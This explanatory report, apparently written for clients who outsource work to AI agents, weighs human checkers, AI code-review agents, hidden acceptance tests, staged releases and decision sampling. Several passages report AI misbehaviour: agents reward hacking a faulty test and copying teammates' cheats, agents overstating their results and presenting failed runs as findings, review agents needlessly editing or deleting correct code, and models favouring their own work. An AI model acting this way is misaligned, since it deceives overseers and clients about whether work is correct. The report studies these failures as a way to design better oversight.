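None of the experiments described here tested people with a daily quota or an error rate near 1%, so applying their results to those conditions is inference. In Beck and colleagues' trial, more than half of the scored answers were wrong, and in Recchia and colleagues' experiments a quarter were. People probably search less carefully when errors are rarer, but these studies can't show by how much. It is also unclear whether the checker would behave more like an expert or an online worker. An experienced claims handler knows the work and may care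 about the result, but a quota creates the same pressure to finish quickly that an online worker faces.

A checker can also do harm by rejecting correct decisions. Let e be the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong, d the share of those errors the checker corrects, and f the share of correct decisions the checker wrongly changes. Checking reduces the total number of errors only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

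Suppose an AI system decides 200 claims a day and gets 1% of them wrong. A checker who corrects half the errors removes one a day, but if the checker also wrongly changes 1% of the 198 correct decisions, that adds about two. To avoid increasing the number of errors, the checker would have to wrongly change no more than about 0.5% of correct decisions. Some errors do more harm than others, however, so an insurer might accept several unnecessary queries to avoid one wrongful refusal, especially if someone else reviews the checker's rejections before they take effect.

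### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Ziadeh and Knoche cite several studies in which people who formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer relied on AI more appropriately and made more accurate decisions. But in studies by Kahn and colleagues and by Recchia and colleagues, people all gave their own answers first, and many still moved towards wrong advice. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers an AI's review only after they have submitted their own comments, but didn't test this.

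Checking a claim without seeing the agent's decision takes longer, because the checker has to repeat much of the agent's work. A vendor that handles 200 claims a day could limit the extra work by hiding the agent's decision on a random 20 of them. If a checker disagreed with the agent on 5% of those claims but rejected only 1% of the decisions that were visible, the vendor would have reason to suspect that the checker was deferring to the agent. Before reading agent-written code, a reviewer could write down what the change must do and how it might fail.

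Half of the judges in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment read AI-written arguments for each answer before talking to the chatbot. They were more accurate than the other judges when the chatbot's initial answer was wrong, though not significantly more accurate overall. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. An insurer could try this by having its agent also set out the best case for paying any claim it refuses.

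Quotas have to be low enough for the checker to read the file. If a proper check of a claim takes six minutes, one person can do 80 in eight hours, and approving 200 in that time would take two and a half people. The evidence that more time than this helps is mixed. In Beck and colleagues' statistical model, participants who spent longer on the task were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct figures. The freelancers with 20 minutes per question did no better than the AI. Lower quotas will probably help most where the checker knows what to look for but lacks the time.

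A client shouldn't treat time spent as proof of attention, either. Participants in Beck and colleagues' trial spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones.

**Rewards for errors found.** The evidence on rewarding people for finding errors is weak, partly because the experiments tested other rewards. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a chance at a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, which had no meaningful effect. Recchia and colleagues offered £6 if an AI became more accurate by imitating the participant's way of questioning the chatbot, also with no significant effect. In their second experiment, a later group of freelancers could earn $15 for most of the questions they answered correctly. Their accuracy was still only 74–75%, though other instructions had changed too.

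A vendor could instead pay checkers for each confirmed error they find. With only two errors a day, the reward would have to be large to outweigh the incentive to meet a quota, and it could encourage checkers to dispute correct decisions. Deducting money for unfounded rejections would reduce that risk but would again give checkers a reason not to disagree.

Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge whether the AI's answers are correct and another fix the rejected ones, so that rejecting an answer creates no extra work for the checker. Their results suggest that this would catch more errors but also produce more false alarms, so it suits work where missing an error is much worse than checking a correct answer twice.

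**Planted errors.** A vendor can measure how well its reviewers check work by planting known errors in it and counting how many they catch. Tufano and colleagues did this in an experiment, and Beck and colleagues propose placing altered items throughout a task. In live work, the vendor would have to remove each planted error before it affected a payment or entered the product.

Suppose the vendor plants 50 errors among a checker's 4,000 claims in a month, and the checker catches 30, or 60%. With so few planted errors, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 46% and 74%. If the same checker also finds 24 real errors, the vendor can estimate that the claims contained

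24 ÷ 0.6 = 40 real errors,

of which about 16 escaped. At an error rate of 1%, the planted errors would also more than double the number the checker meets, which might help to keep the checker alert.

The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of wrong digits but 31% of errors in applying the rules. If the real errors were mostly errors in applying the rules and the checker caught 31% of them, the 24 errors found would imply about 77 in total, with 53 missed. A vendor that planted only typing mistakes would make its checkers look far better than they were. A client could avoid this by choosing the planted errors itself, using mistakes that had previously reached live use.

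## AI agents that review other agents' work

A vendor whose human reviewers are too few or miss too much can use a review agent. This is an AI agent that reviews code or decisions, whether a person or another agent produced them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI was reviewing most pull requests by April 2026. Nearly all the research on how well review agents work is about code.

### How a review agent works

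Suppose an agent at the bank's vendor has written the card-expiry warning and opened a pull request. The review agent receives the diff (a list of the lines added and removed), the author's description and a copy of the repository. The underlying model then repeatedly chooses an action, such as opening a file or searching for a function's name, and reads the result before choosing the next. It might look up how the bank's system stores expiry dates and find that the system records the first day of the month, although cards stay valid until the last. Finally, the agent lists its findings, with the most serious first.

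Yang and colleagues found that reading and searching files made up 75% of their review agents' steps, while running code made up only 8%. Some models also took many more steps than others. Half of GPT-5.6 Sol's reviews were over by step 17, compared with step 35 for Claude Opus 5.

Commercial products can be more elaborate. Anthropic's guide to its Code Review product describes several agents that examine a change at the same time, each looking for a different kind of problem. A further step checks their findings against how the code behaves to filter out false alarms. The product then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and attaches each comment to the relevant line. A company can add its own instructions, such as a rule that log files must never contain email addresses. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15–25.

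The product can't approve or block a change, so developers can still merge code if a review fails or the company reaches its monthly spending limit. A vendor that has switched on AI review may therefore have merged changes that no agent examined. A client should ask how many reviews were completed.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the system. It also reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because an engineer can ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

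### How many bugs review agents catch

CRBugBench, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, tests review agents on bugs that people have confirmed. Half of its 1,000 public tasks use bugs that human reviewers spotted before anyone merged the change. The researchers found these bugs by searching 98 open-source projects for review comments that pointed out a bug and led to a fix.

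The other half use bugs that got past review. To find them, the researchers started from a later change that fixed a reported bug, noted which lines the fix altered or deleted, and used the project's history to find the pull request that had last touched those lines. That pull request usually introduced the bug, but sometimes it had only reorganised the code, so the researchers used an AI model to screen out those cases. They then checked a sample of 40 bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real bugs that a reviewer could have detected.

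Each agent received the repository as it stood at the time, without its later history or any indication that the change contained a bug. It succeeded if a majority of three AI models judged that one of its first five findings described the bug.

| Model behind the agent | Bugs human reviewers had caught | Bugs human reviewers had missed | Average | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | $1.22 |
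| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 55.9% | $0.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | $1.77 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | $2.97 |

The best result rose from 47.7% in February 2026 to 71.9% in July and has probably risen further since, because newer models have come out. A review by Claude Opus 5 took about ten minutes.

The number of bugs a reviewing agent catches also depends on the effort level the vendor sets. GPT-5.6 Luna caught about 57% of the bugs at its highest level and 36% at its lowest, but the highest level cost 23 times as much. The logs that a client asks for should therefore record the effort level as well as the model version.

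CRBugBench doesn't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 listed about six findings per review, and the benchmark checks only whether one of them matches the known bug. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a similar benchmark, therefore also measures the share of an agent's comments that a developer could act on.

### Why agents do worse on private code

Yang and colleagues also built 800 tasks from two very large private repositories at one company. Agents caught fewer bugs there, with a fall of "up to 25.5%". The paper doesn't specify whether this fall is relative or in percentage points, but it gives other differences of this kind in points, so this one is probably in points too. An agent that caught 71.9% of bugs in public code would then catch 46.4% in private code, or 53.6% if the fall is relative. The 25.5% is the largest fall among four models, so the best agent's rate may have fallen less.

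One reason is that bugs in the private code were harder to see in the change itself. A reviewer could recognise 46.1% of the public bugs from the diff alone, but only 22.8% of the private ones. The others required knowledge of the project, a look at other files or a test run. This difference explained only about a fifth of the gap. The private repositories were also much larger, averaging more than 100,000 source files compared with about 3,000 for the public ones. Another possible reason is that models saw some of the public projects, including the later bug fixes, during training.

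The private results are the better guide to outsourced work, though they come from a single company. A bank's custom software is probably smaller than those repositories, but it depends on rules that aren't explained in the code.

The six strongest models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews and reported something about that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. The code author's explanations sometimes misled the models. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the pull request's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do.

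Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this weakness by asking AI models to look for security flaws in code and giving them notes from an analysis tool, some of them false. A false assurance that the code contained a necessary safety check lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Having a model first verify each note separately raised accuracy by 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second was smaller and not significant.

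An agent that writes code usually also writes the description of it, so it can pass its own misunderstanding on to the reviewer. A vendor could have the review agent compare the code with the bank's original request before it reads that description.

### How much people's and agents' misses overlap

The formula for escaped errors assumes that checks miss errors independently, which can be tested with CRBugBench. Claude Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 35.8% of those they had missed, so it was about 1.75 times as likely to miss a bug if the reviewers had missed it too.

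Human reviewers caught half of the bugs in the benchmark. The share that both the reviewers and the agent missed is

0.5 × 35.8% = 17.9%,

so together they caught 82.1%. If the agent's misses had nothing to do with people's, it would have missed its average of 28.1% in both groups. The share that both missed would then have been

0.5 × 28.1% = 14.05%,

and together they would have caught about 86%. The overlap therefore lets about 27% more bugs escape than the independence assumption predicts.

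The researchers put 500 bugs of each kind into the benchmark, so the human rate is 50% by design and does not measure how well people review. The benchmark also omits bugs that nobody found. Including them would lower the rates for both people and agents, and would probably increase the overlap, since some bugs are hard for everyone. The 82.1% combines separate reviews, and people who see an agent's comments first may find fewer bugs of their own.

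Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for this overlap. If two checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. For people and Claude Opus 5 in CRBugBench, ρ works out to about 0.17.

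### Whether a different model should do the review

The overlap in mistakes could be greater when one AI model reviews another's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Evidence is mixed on whether using a reviewer from another developer helps.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether factual claims were true. When they paired models from different families instead of the same family, the correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under another method of reading the models' judgments.

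Suppose two review agents each miss 28.1% of bugs. If their errors correlate on code as they do on factual claims, the formula gives the share of bugs both would miss as about 15.2% for agents from the same family and 13.1% for agents from different families. A second agent from the same family that missed only 20% would lower that share to 12.1%, so in this example choosing a more accurate second agent helps more than choosing one from a different family.

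CRBugBench reports a similar pattern. A single review caught 57.3% of the public bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 60.8% when it combined three of its own reviews and 59.8% when it combined reviews from three different models, but either method cost more than three times as much as a single review.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of models on 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a solution, and a second read it and submitted a final version without running the code.

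| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Solutions fixed | Solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Codex GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |

Review by a different model helped when the reviewer was the stronger programmer and did harm when it was the weaker one. The stronger model also left the reviewer only 10 wrong solutions that it could fix and 106 correct ones that it could break, much like a claims checker who sees two errors in 200 decisions. Newer models are now available, and contest problems come with complete instructions, unlike most of a vendor's work.

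Using a different model as the reviewer may matter more for errors that depend on specialised knowledge. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs planted in code written by a Claude model. For five bugs that required knowledge of a particular business, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug and the model. The test is too small to show which model to choose, but it suggests that a vendor should give its review agents the client's rules in writing, whichever models it uses.

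A model might also favour its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judged the same action more leniently when it appeared to be their own, and that the effect was largest for incorrect code. Other research finds little favouritism when the model doesn't know who the author is. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku preferred its own solutions to DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but other models, including DeepSeek, preferred Claude's solutions about 64% of the time. Much of the remaining difference came from a preference for code with written explanations. Once the researchers standardised the style, no model showed a significant preference for its own code.

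*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that early studies confused models' favouritism towards their own work with real differences in quality. A sensible precaution is to start each review in a new session, with no sign of who wrote the code. This takes almost no effort, but it does not prevent errors that the writing and reviewing models share.

AI products already commonly review code they wrote themselves. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 agent-written pull requests with an AI review, and in 84% of them the same product had written and reviewed the code. Some products can run several models, so the share written and reviewed by the same model may be lower. At OpenAI, however, the code generator and the reviewer were part of the same model, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz,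 2025).

### When agents object to correct code

False alarms matter too, because a reviewer that rejects everything would catch every bug. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five older models whether short programs met their written requirements. On one set of correct programs, GPT-4o rejected 26% when asked only for a verdict and 73% when also asked to explain the problem and fix it. The models most often cited supposed logic errors, and some also invented requirements.

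Newer models do much better. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment with six of them and found that some of the supposedly correct programs contained bugs. With the labels corrected, the models wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when giving only a verdict and 5.9% when they also had to give an explanation and a fix. They accepted only about 1% of faulty programs, a far smaller share than agents miss in CRBugBench, probably because the programs were short.

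Even a low rate of false alarms can be a burden if most code is correct. If 10 programs in 100 are faulty, a reviewer with the 5.9% false-alarm rate rejects nearly all 10 and about 5 of the other 90, so about one rejection in three is wrong. If only 1 in 100 is faulty, about six rejections in seven are wrong. A developer who keeps seeing wrong rejections may start to ignore them all.

Review agents that are allowed to edit code may also change or delete code that needs no correction. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) had agents review and fix five pull requests that contained nothing to fix. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code needlessly in 64% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 80% and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. When an automated rule checker first reported no problems, the agents always left the code alone. The instruction to "fix" a change may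 lead agents to assume that something is wrong. A vendor can reduce the risk by having review agents comment without editing, or by testing their edits as it would any other new code.

False alarms may also slow projects down. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that open-source projects merged 45% of pull requests reviewed only by agents and 68% of those reviewed only by people. Many of the agents' comments on abandoned changes had little substance. But maintainers may have left some pull requests to the agents because they never wanted the changes, so these figures don't show that AI review caused the lower merge rate.

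### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents in a team can learn bad habits from one another's code, such as reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how easily this happens.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. For example, the bank might want a warning 30 days before a card expires, but a test mistakenly expects 31. An honest agent would write correct code and fail the test, or report that the test is faulty. A cheating agent would write code that returns 31 for the card in the test and 30 for every other card, a workaround that the instructions explicitly forbade.

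Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions. When an agent saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, it cheated 94% of the time, compared with 4% when it saw only honest work. When Vaid told lone agents that the system would accept any code that passed the tests, 30 of 68 cheated.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, even though it ran on the same model as the agents doing the work, but this did not stop agents from copying the cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always with a rejection beside it, 59 went on to cheat themselves. The reviewer would presumably reject most of those copies too if it examined each one. The danger is greater where work is accepted once it passes automated tests, or where agents review only a sample of the changes.

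Fewer agents cheated when an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test before the record showed the cheat as accepted (20%) than when the warning came afterwards (82%). In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The results don't show how often this happens at real vendors, because every problem contained a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The effect of having seen a cheat largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes.

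Even so, a vendor's agents share a repository much as Vaid's agents shared a record. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see. A vendor that discovers a cheat should also search for copies of it, because one accepted shortcut can lead to many related errors.

### Replacing human reviewers or working with them

Whether an agent can replace human reviewers depends heavily on the code. At Jones's average rates, about 23 errors in 100 escape if the only checks are unit, system and acceptance testing. Adding a review agent that catches 71.9% of errors would cut this to 6.6, about the same as adding the author's rereading and a human peer review instead. An agent that catches 46.4%, the lower estimate for private code, would leave 12.5, almost twice as many. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the agent and the tests miss errors independently,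 and it applies a rate measured on known bugs to all errors.

The best agent caught 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, which supports adding an agent much more than it supports removing people. Yang and colleagues recommend letting agents review alone only when a change is narrow and its consequences are minor. They found that agents did worse on large changes, changes that mixed several kinds of files, and bug fixes, so a vendor could send these to its most experienced people.

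People and agents also seem to be good at finding different kinds of bugs. In CRBugBench, people did relatively better on bugs that make code harder to maintain, and relatively worse on severe bugs and reliability problems. This fits the idea that agents keep searching for subtle faults, while people care about how easy the code will be to work with later.

But the way the researchers collected the bugs could produce the same pattern. A bug that human reviewers missed entered the benchmark only if someone later reported and fixed it. Users are likely to report a severe failure, but few would notice code that is merely hard to maintain. The benchmark may therefore omit many maintenance problems that reviewers missed, which would make the reviewers look better at finding such problems than they are. It may also omit minor bugs they missed, which would make them look worse at catching severe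 ones by comparison.

Pairing an agent with a human reviewer is useful only if the person actually reviews the code. In CRBugBench, the agent missed 20.4% of the bugs that people had caught. If that rate holds, a person who catches half of all bugs adds about 10 percentage points to what the agent catches alone, while a person who approves almost everything and catches only 10% adds about 2.

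## Acceptance tests and monitoring by the client

A client that can't rely on the vendor's reviewers can still judge software by what it does. Most clients never read a vendor's code, even when people wrote it. They pay for software that does what they need, such as producing invoices with the right totals. If a client can test that well enough, it may not matter much whether anyone read the code.

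Acceptance tests would have to become far better to replace review. If a vendor dropped both the author's rereading and the peer review, the acceptance test would have to catch 82% of the errors that reach it to let no more escape than before. Jones's average for acceptance tests is 35%. A client can make up some of the difference with clearer requirements, tests the vendor doesn't see, a gradual release and monitoring.

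### An invoice program that passes every supplied test

Suppose a wholesaler sells stationery, which carries 20% tax, and books, which carry none. It asks its vendor for a program that "adds the right tax to each invoice" and supplies three examples as tests. The vendor's agent writes a program that applies the first item's tax rate to the whole invoice.

| Invoice | Among the supplied tests? | Correct total | Program's total |
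|---|---|---|---|
| £100 of stationery | Yes | £120 | £120 |
| £100 of books | Yes | £100 | £100 |
| £50 of pens, £30 of paper | Yes | £96 | £96 |
| £100 of stationery, then £50 of books | No | £170 | £180 |
| £50 of books, then £100 of stationery | No | £170 | £150 |

Anyone who read the code carefully would probably spot the mistake. The supplied tests can't reveal it, because none of them mixes the two rates.

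A better requirement would be "calculate the tax on each item separately", with a mixed invoice as a worked example. An example that gives both the input and the correct result is also a test, so a client that writes its requirements this way has some of its acceptance tests before the work begins.

Clients also leave out rules that seem too obvious to write down. Suppose audiobooks carry the 20% tax although printed books don't, and everyone in the wholesaler's accounts department knows it. If nobody tells the vendor, the program will treat audiobooks like printed books, and tests based on the written requirements won't catch the error.

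### Why an agent's tests of its own code are weak evidence

When one agent writes both the program and its tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. An agent that assumes every invoice has a single tax rate will probably test only such invoices. It may also run the finished program and record the output as the expected answer, so the test only checks that the program still does what it did before. Agents also sometimes pass a test without doing the task.

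An agent's account of its results can be unreliable too. The research group Epoch AI asked agents to discover a technique for training AI models that would match a recent one developed by humans. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the agents achieved at most 15% of the human technique's gains but overstated their success. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe in *We tried to automate Epoch* a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented those failures as a key finding about the models. These were research tasks, but an agent that misread a failed software test in the same way would give the client a confident but wrong report.

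A client should therefore ask for the tests and run them itself instead of accepting a summary. It can also check how well the tests detect errors by putting small faults, such as a wrong tax rate, into a copy of the program and counting how many make a test fail. Planting errors among a claims checker's cases works the same way. If the tests catch only 60 of 100 planted faults, they probably miss many real ones. A high score is less informative, because changing existing code doesn't reveal a rule that the program leaves out.

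### Tests the client keeps to itself

The wholesaler could prepare 200 test invoices, give the vendor 120 and keep the other 80. If the program passes all 120 but only 60 of the 80, the agent probably fitted it to the 120 examples without learning the rule. Vaid recommended hidden tests for a similar reason, to keep agents from passing acceptance tests by cheating.

A test is no longer hidden once the vendor has seen it, so after a failure the client can describe the problem rather than share the test, and write a new test for the corrected version. The client should also run the tests on its own computers, since agents may be able to read whatever is on the vendor's.

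A hidden test can also be unfair. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, from OpenAI, gives an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark that uses hidden tests to check agents' solutions to real problems from open-source projects. One test required the program to issue a warning in exact words. The written problem didn't mention the warning, so a good solution would almost certainly have failed. A client that tested a vendor this way would reject sound work and be at fault in the dispute that followed. Each hidden test should follow from a written requirement. If the wholesaler's accountant writes a test that includes an audiobook and can't find the rule in the requirements, the wholesaler has discovered the omission while it is still easy to correct.

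The number of tests limits what a client can conclude from them. If the wholesaler draws its 80 invoices at random from real ones and the program gets them all right, the wholesaler can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3.7%. On a million invoices a year, that allows up to 37,000 mistakes. To confirm a 99% service level with the same confidence, the wholesaler needs about 300 invoices without an error. Random invoices are good for estimating the error rate, but they include few rare cases, so the client also needs to test invoices chosen to be awkward.

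### How much passing work people would reject

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on what hidden tests miss. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that developers had screened for unfair tests. Four maintainers, who decide which changes enter an open-source project, reviewed 296 agent-written changes, 265 of which had passed the hidden tests. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

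Based on the published figures, the maintainers would have merged only about 37% of the agents' passing changes. But they would also have merged only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, so part of the shortfall reflects strict or inconsistent reviewers. The agents' rate was about 55% of the rate for human-written changes, so METR concludes that roughly half of the passing changes would not be merged.

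Some of the rejected changes were poorly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the reported problem. A client might not mind poorly written code, but The Decoder points out that many of the rejections were for functional errors, which would have been reason to reject a change even if the maintainers had cared only about what the software did.

The 37% is not a good estimate for a vendor's code in late 2026. The study covered five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all at least a year old by then. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a vendor's agents can revise their work. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the quality problems. But the tasks were easy by a vendor's standards, since the human solutions averaged about 17 changed lines. METR's *Research Update* (2025) had looked at 18 larger tasks and found that agents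 often wrote working code that was hard to use as it was, because of missing tests, poor formatting or low quality.

Epoch AI tests agents running newer models on work its own staff do and grades the results by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task in November 2026. On average, Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. In October, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65%. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The two rounds may not be strictly comparable.

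Hong and colleagues wrote that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of the October results if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 82% doesn't mean that 82% of the work was acceptable. They had removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work, so Epoch's averages probably understate how well they would do on a well-specified piece of software.

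The Remote Labor Index comes closer to a client's decision because human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept an agent's work on a freelance project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. When the index began, the best agent met it on 2.5%. The projects include architecture, animation and audio as well as web apps, so the low rates are a poor guide to how agents perform on code alone.

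### Releasing to a few users first

Since some errors will pass any set of tests, a client can limit the damage by using new software for a small share of its work at first. Suppose the wholesaler sends a million invoices a year and uses the new program for 5% of the first week's invoices, or about 960. If 1% of invoices mix tax rates, about 10 customers receive a wrong total, compared with about 190 under a full release.

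Rarer errors may not show up at all. If an error affects a share r of invoices, the chance that at least one of n invoices contains it is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If an error affects one invoice in a thousand, the chance that a trial includes at least one affected invoice is about 62% after one week of 960 invoices and 94% after three weeks at the same rate. Somebody still has to notice the error, and a customer whose bill is £20 too low may not complain. A trial in June can't reveal a mistake in a rule that applies only at the end of the tax year, and a trial limited to shops that buy only stationery can't reveal a mistake in invoices that combine stationery with other goods.

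If the new program replaces an old one, the wholesaler can run both on the same invoices, send only the old program's results and examine every difference. It would then find the mixed-rate error before any customer did. This works only where the old program was right, and it doesn't help with new features.

### Monitoring and reversal

After a full release, the client can watch for crashes, complaints, refunds and unusual totals, but totals can be misleading. In the example, the wholesaler's program charges £10 too much tax when the stationery comes first and £20 too little when the books do. If stationery comes first on two of every three such invoices, the errors cancel and the total tax collected looks normal. The client would do better to recalculate a sample of individual invoices every week.

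When monitoring reveals a fault, the client can restore the previous version if it has kept a copy and can do so without waiting for the vendor. That stops new errors but doesn't correct the incorrect invoices customers have already received. To find those, the client needs a record of which version produced each invoice.

Errors are harder to reverse when the vendor's AI runs a service, as it might in claims handling, than when it writes a program that then stays the same. In SCL's *Outsourcing Contracts and AI* (2026), lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright note that some AI systems keep learning after the client has accepted them, so the usual procedure for approving changes may not cover what they later do. Correcting a fault could also require a major overhaul, whereas ordinary software might only need to be restored to an earlier version. The lawyers suggest that the vendor commit to continued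 testing and to controls that let a person override or reverse the AI's output or stop the AI. They add that contracts for office work often lack the terms on incidents and repair times that are normal for software.

A client in this position can rerun its hidden tests every month and after each change of model. A drop in the pass rate is a sign that the service has changed since the client accepted it. The client will need to replace some of the tests regularly, because each run exposes the test cases to the vendor's system.

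### Faults that don't affect the results

Some serious faults leave every invoice correct. Suppose customers can view their invoices online, and the program lets anyone open another customer's invoice by changing the number in the web address. The pages load normally, so a tester will find the flaw only by trying to open someone else's invoice. Monitoring will reveal it only if the client records who opens which invoice and checks that record. Security therefore has to be tested separately, by people or agents who try to misuse the program.

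Code can also work well today but be hard to change. If the agent wrote the 20% tax rate in 40 places, nobody will notice until the government changes the rate. Before accepting the program, the wholesaler could ask for a small change and see how long it takes and what else breaks, or pay an outside developer to read part of the code.

This problem may become less serious as agents take over maintenance, since an agent can edit 40 places in moments. METR also expects that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more code. But if an agent misses one of the 40 places, it will leave a new error, and the client will again depend on its tests to find it.

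### How agents make broad testing cheaper

Agents also help the client by making tests much less work to write and run. On the project whose time record Ramasubbu and colleagues published, the vendor's staff spent hundreds of hours preparing and running acceptance tests. Agents can write thousands of test cases in far less time and rerun them after every change.

Some of these tests don't require anyone to know the right answer. The order of the items on an invoice should never affect the total, so an agent could generate 10,000 invoices, shuffle the items on each and look for totals that change. The wholesaler's program would fail as soon as the agent shuffled an invoice that mixed books and stationery.

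The wholesaler could also give the written requirements to a second agent, which would write its own version of the program without seeing the first. If the two versions disagree on 40 of the 10,000 invoices, a person has to examine only those 40. This comparison misses any mistake that both agents make, and AI models tend to make the same mistakes. If the requirements don't mention audiobooks, both versions may leave them untaxed.

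A client with clear requirements may therefore be able to check more of what it buys than it could when a few employees tried the software by hand. Agents can also help with the requirements. Before anyone writes the program, an agent could read the wholesaler's product list and ask which tax rate applies to audiobooks, and someone in the accounts department would have to know the answer.

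## Outsourced decisions in content moderation, claims and office work

A wholesaler can run an invoice program thousands of times before any customer sees the result, but an insurer that pays a vendor to decide storm claims can seldom test the vendor's agent that way. It can try the agent on old claims whose outcomes it trusts, but each new claim depends on its own facts, and two experienced adjusters may disagree about whether a storm or years of neglect damaged a roof. Each decision also affects someone as soon as the vendor issues it.

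If no second person approves each decision, as maker-checker requires, the insurer learns about errors mainly from complaints, appeals and samples of finished cases. Complaints and appeals reveal some errors much more often than others. A homeowner may object to being paid too little but probably won't object to being paid too much. On a social network, people have a reason to object when a moderator removes their posts, but a scam that stays up comes to light only if somebody recognises and reports it. A large enough random sample can reveal both the errors people complain about and those they don't.

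### What a sample of decisions can find

As with the wholesaler's trial release, the chance that a random sample of n cases includes at least one example of an error affecting a share p of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the insurer's vendor decides 10,000 claims a month and a quality team re-examines 200 of them.

| Share of claims affected | Wrong claims in the month | Chance the sample includes at least one | Chance it includes two or more |
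|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 87% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 63% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 18% | 2% |

The last column matters because a single wrong claim looks like an isolated slip. The team is more likely to suspect a pattern when it sees two similar ones.

These chances assume that the team recognises every error it looks at. If it recognises only 60% of them, the chance of finding the error that affects 0.5% of claims falls from 63% to 45%. Larger samples help but quickly become expensive. For a 95% chance of including an error that affects 0.1% of claims, the insurer needs a sample of almost 3,000, which takes about 300 hours to check at six minutes a claim.

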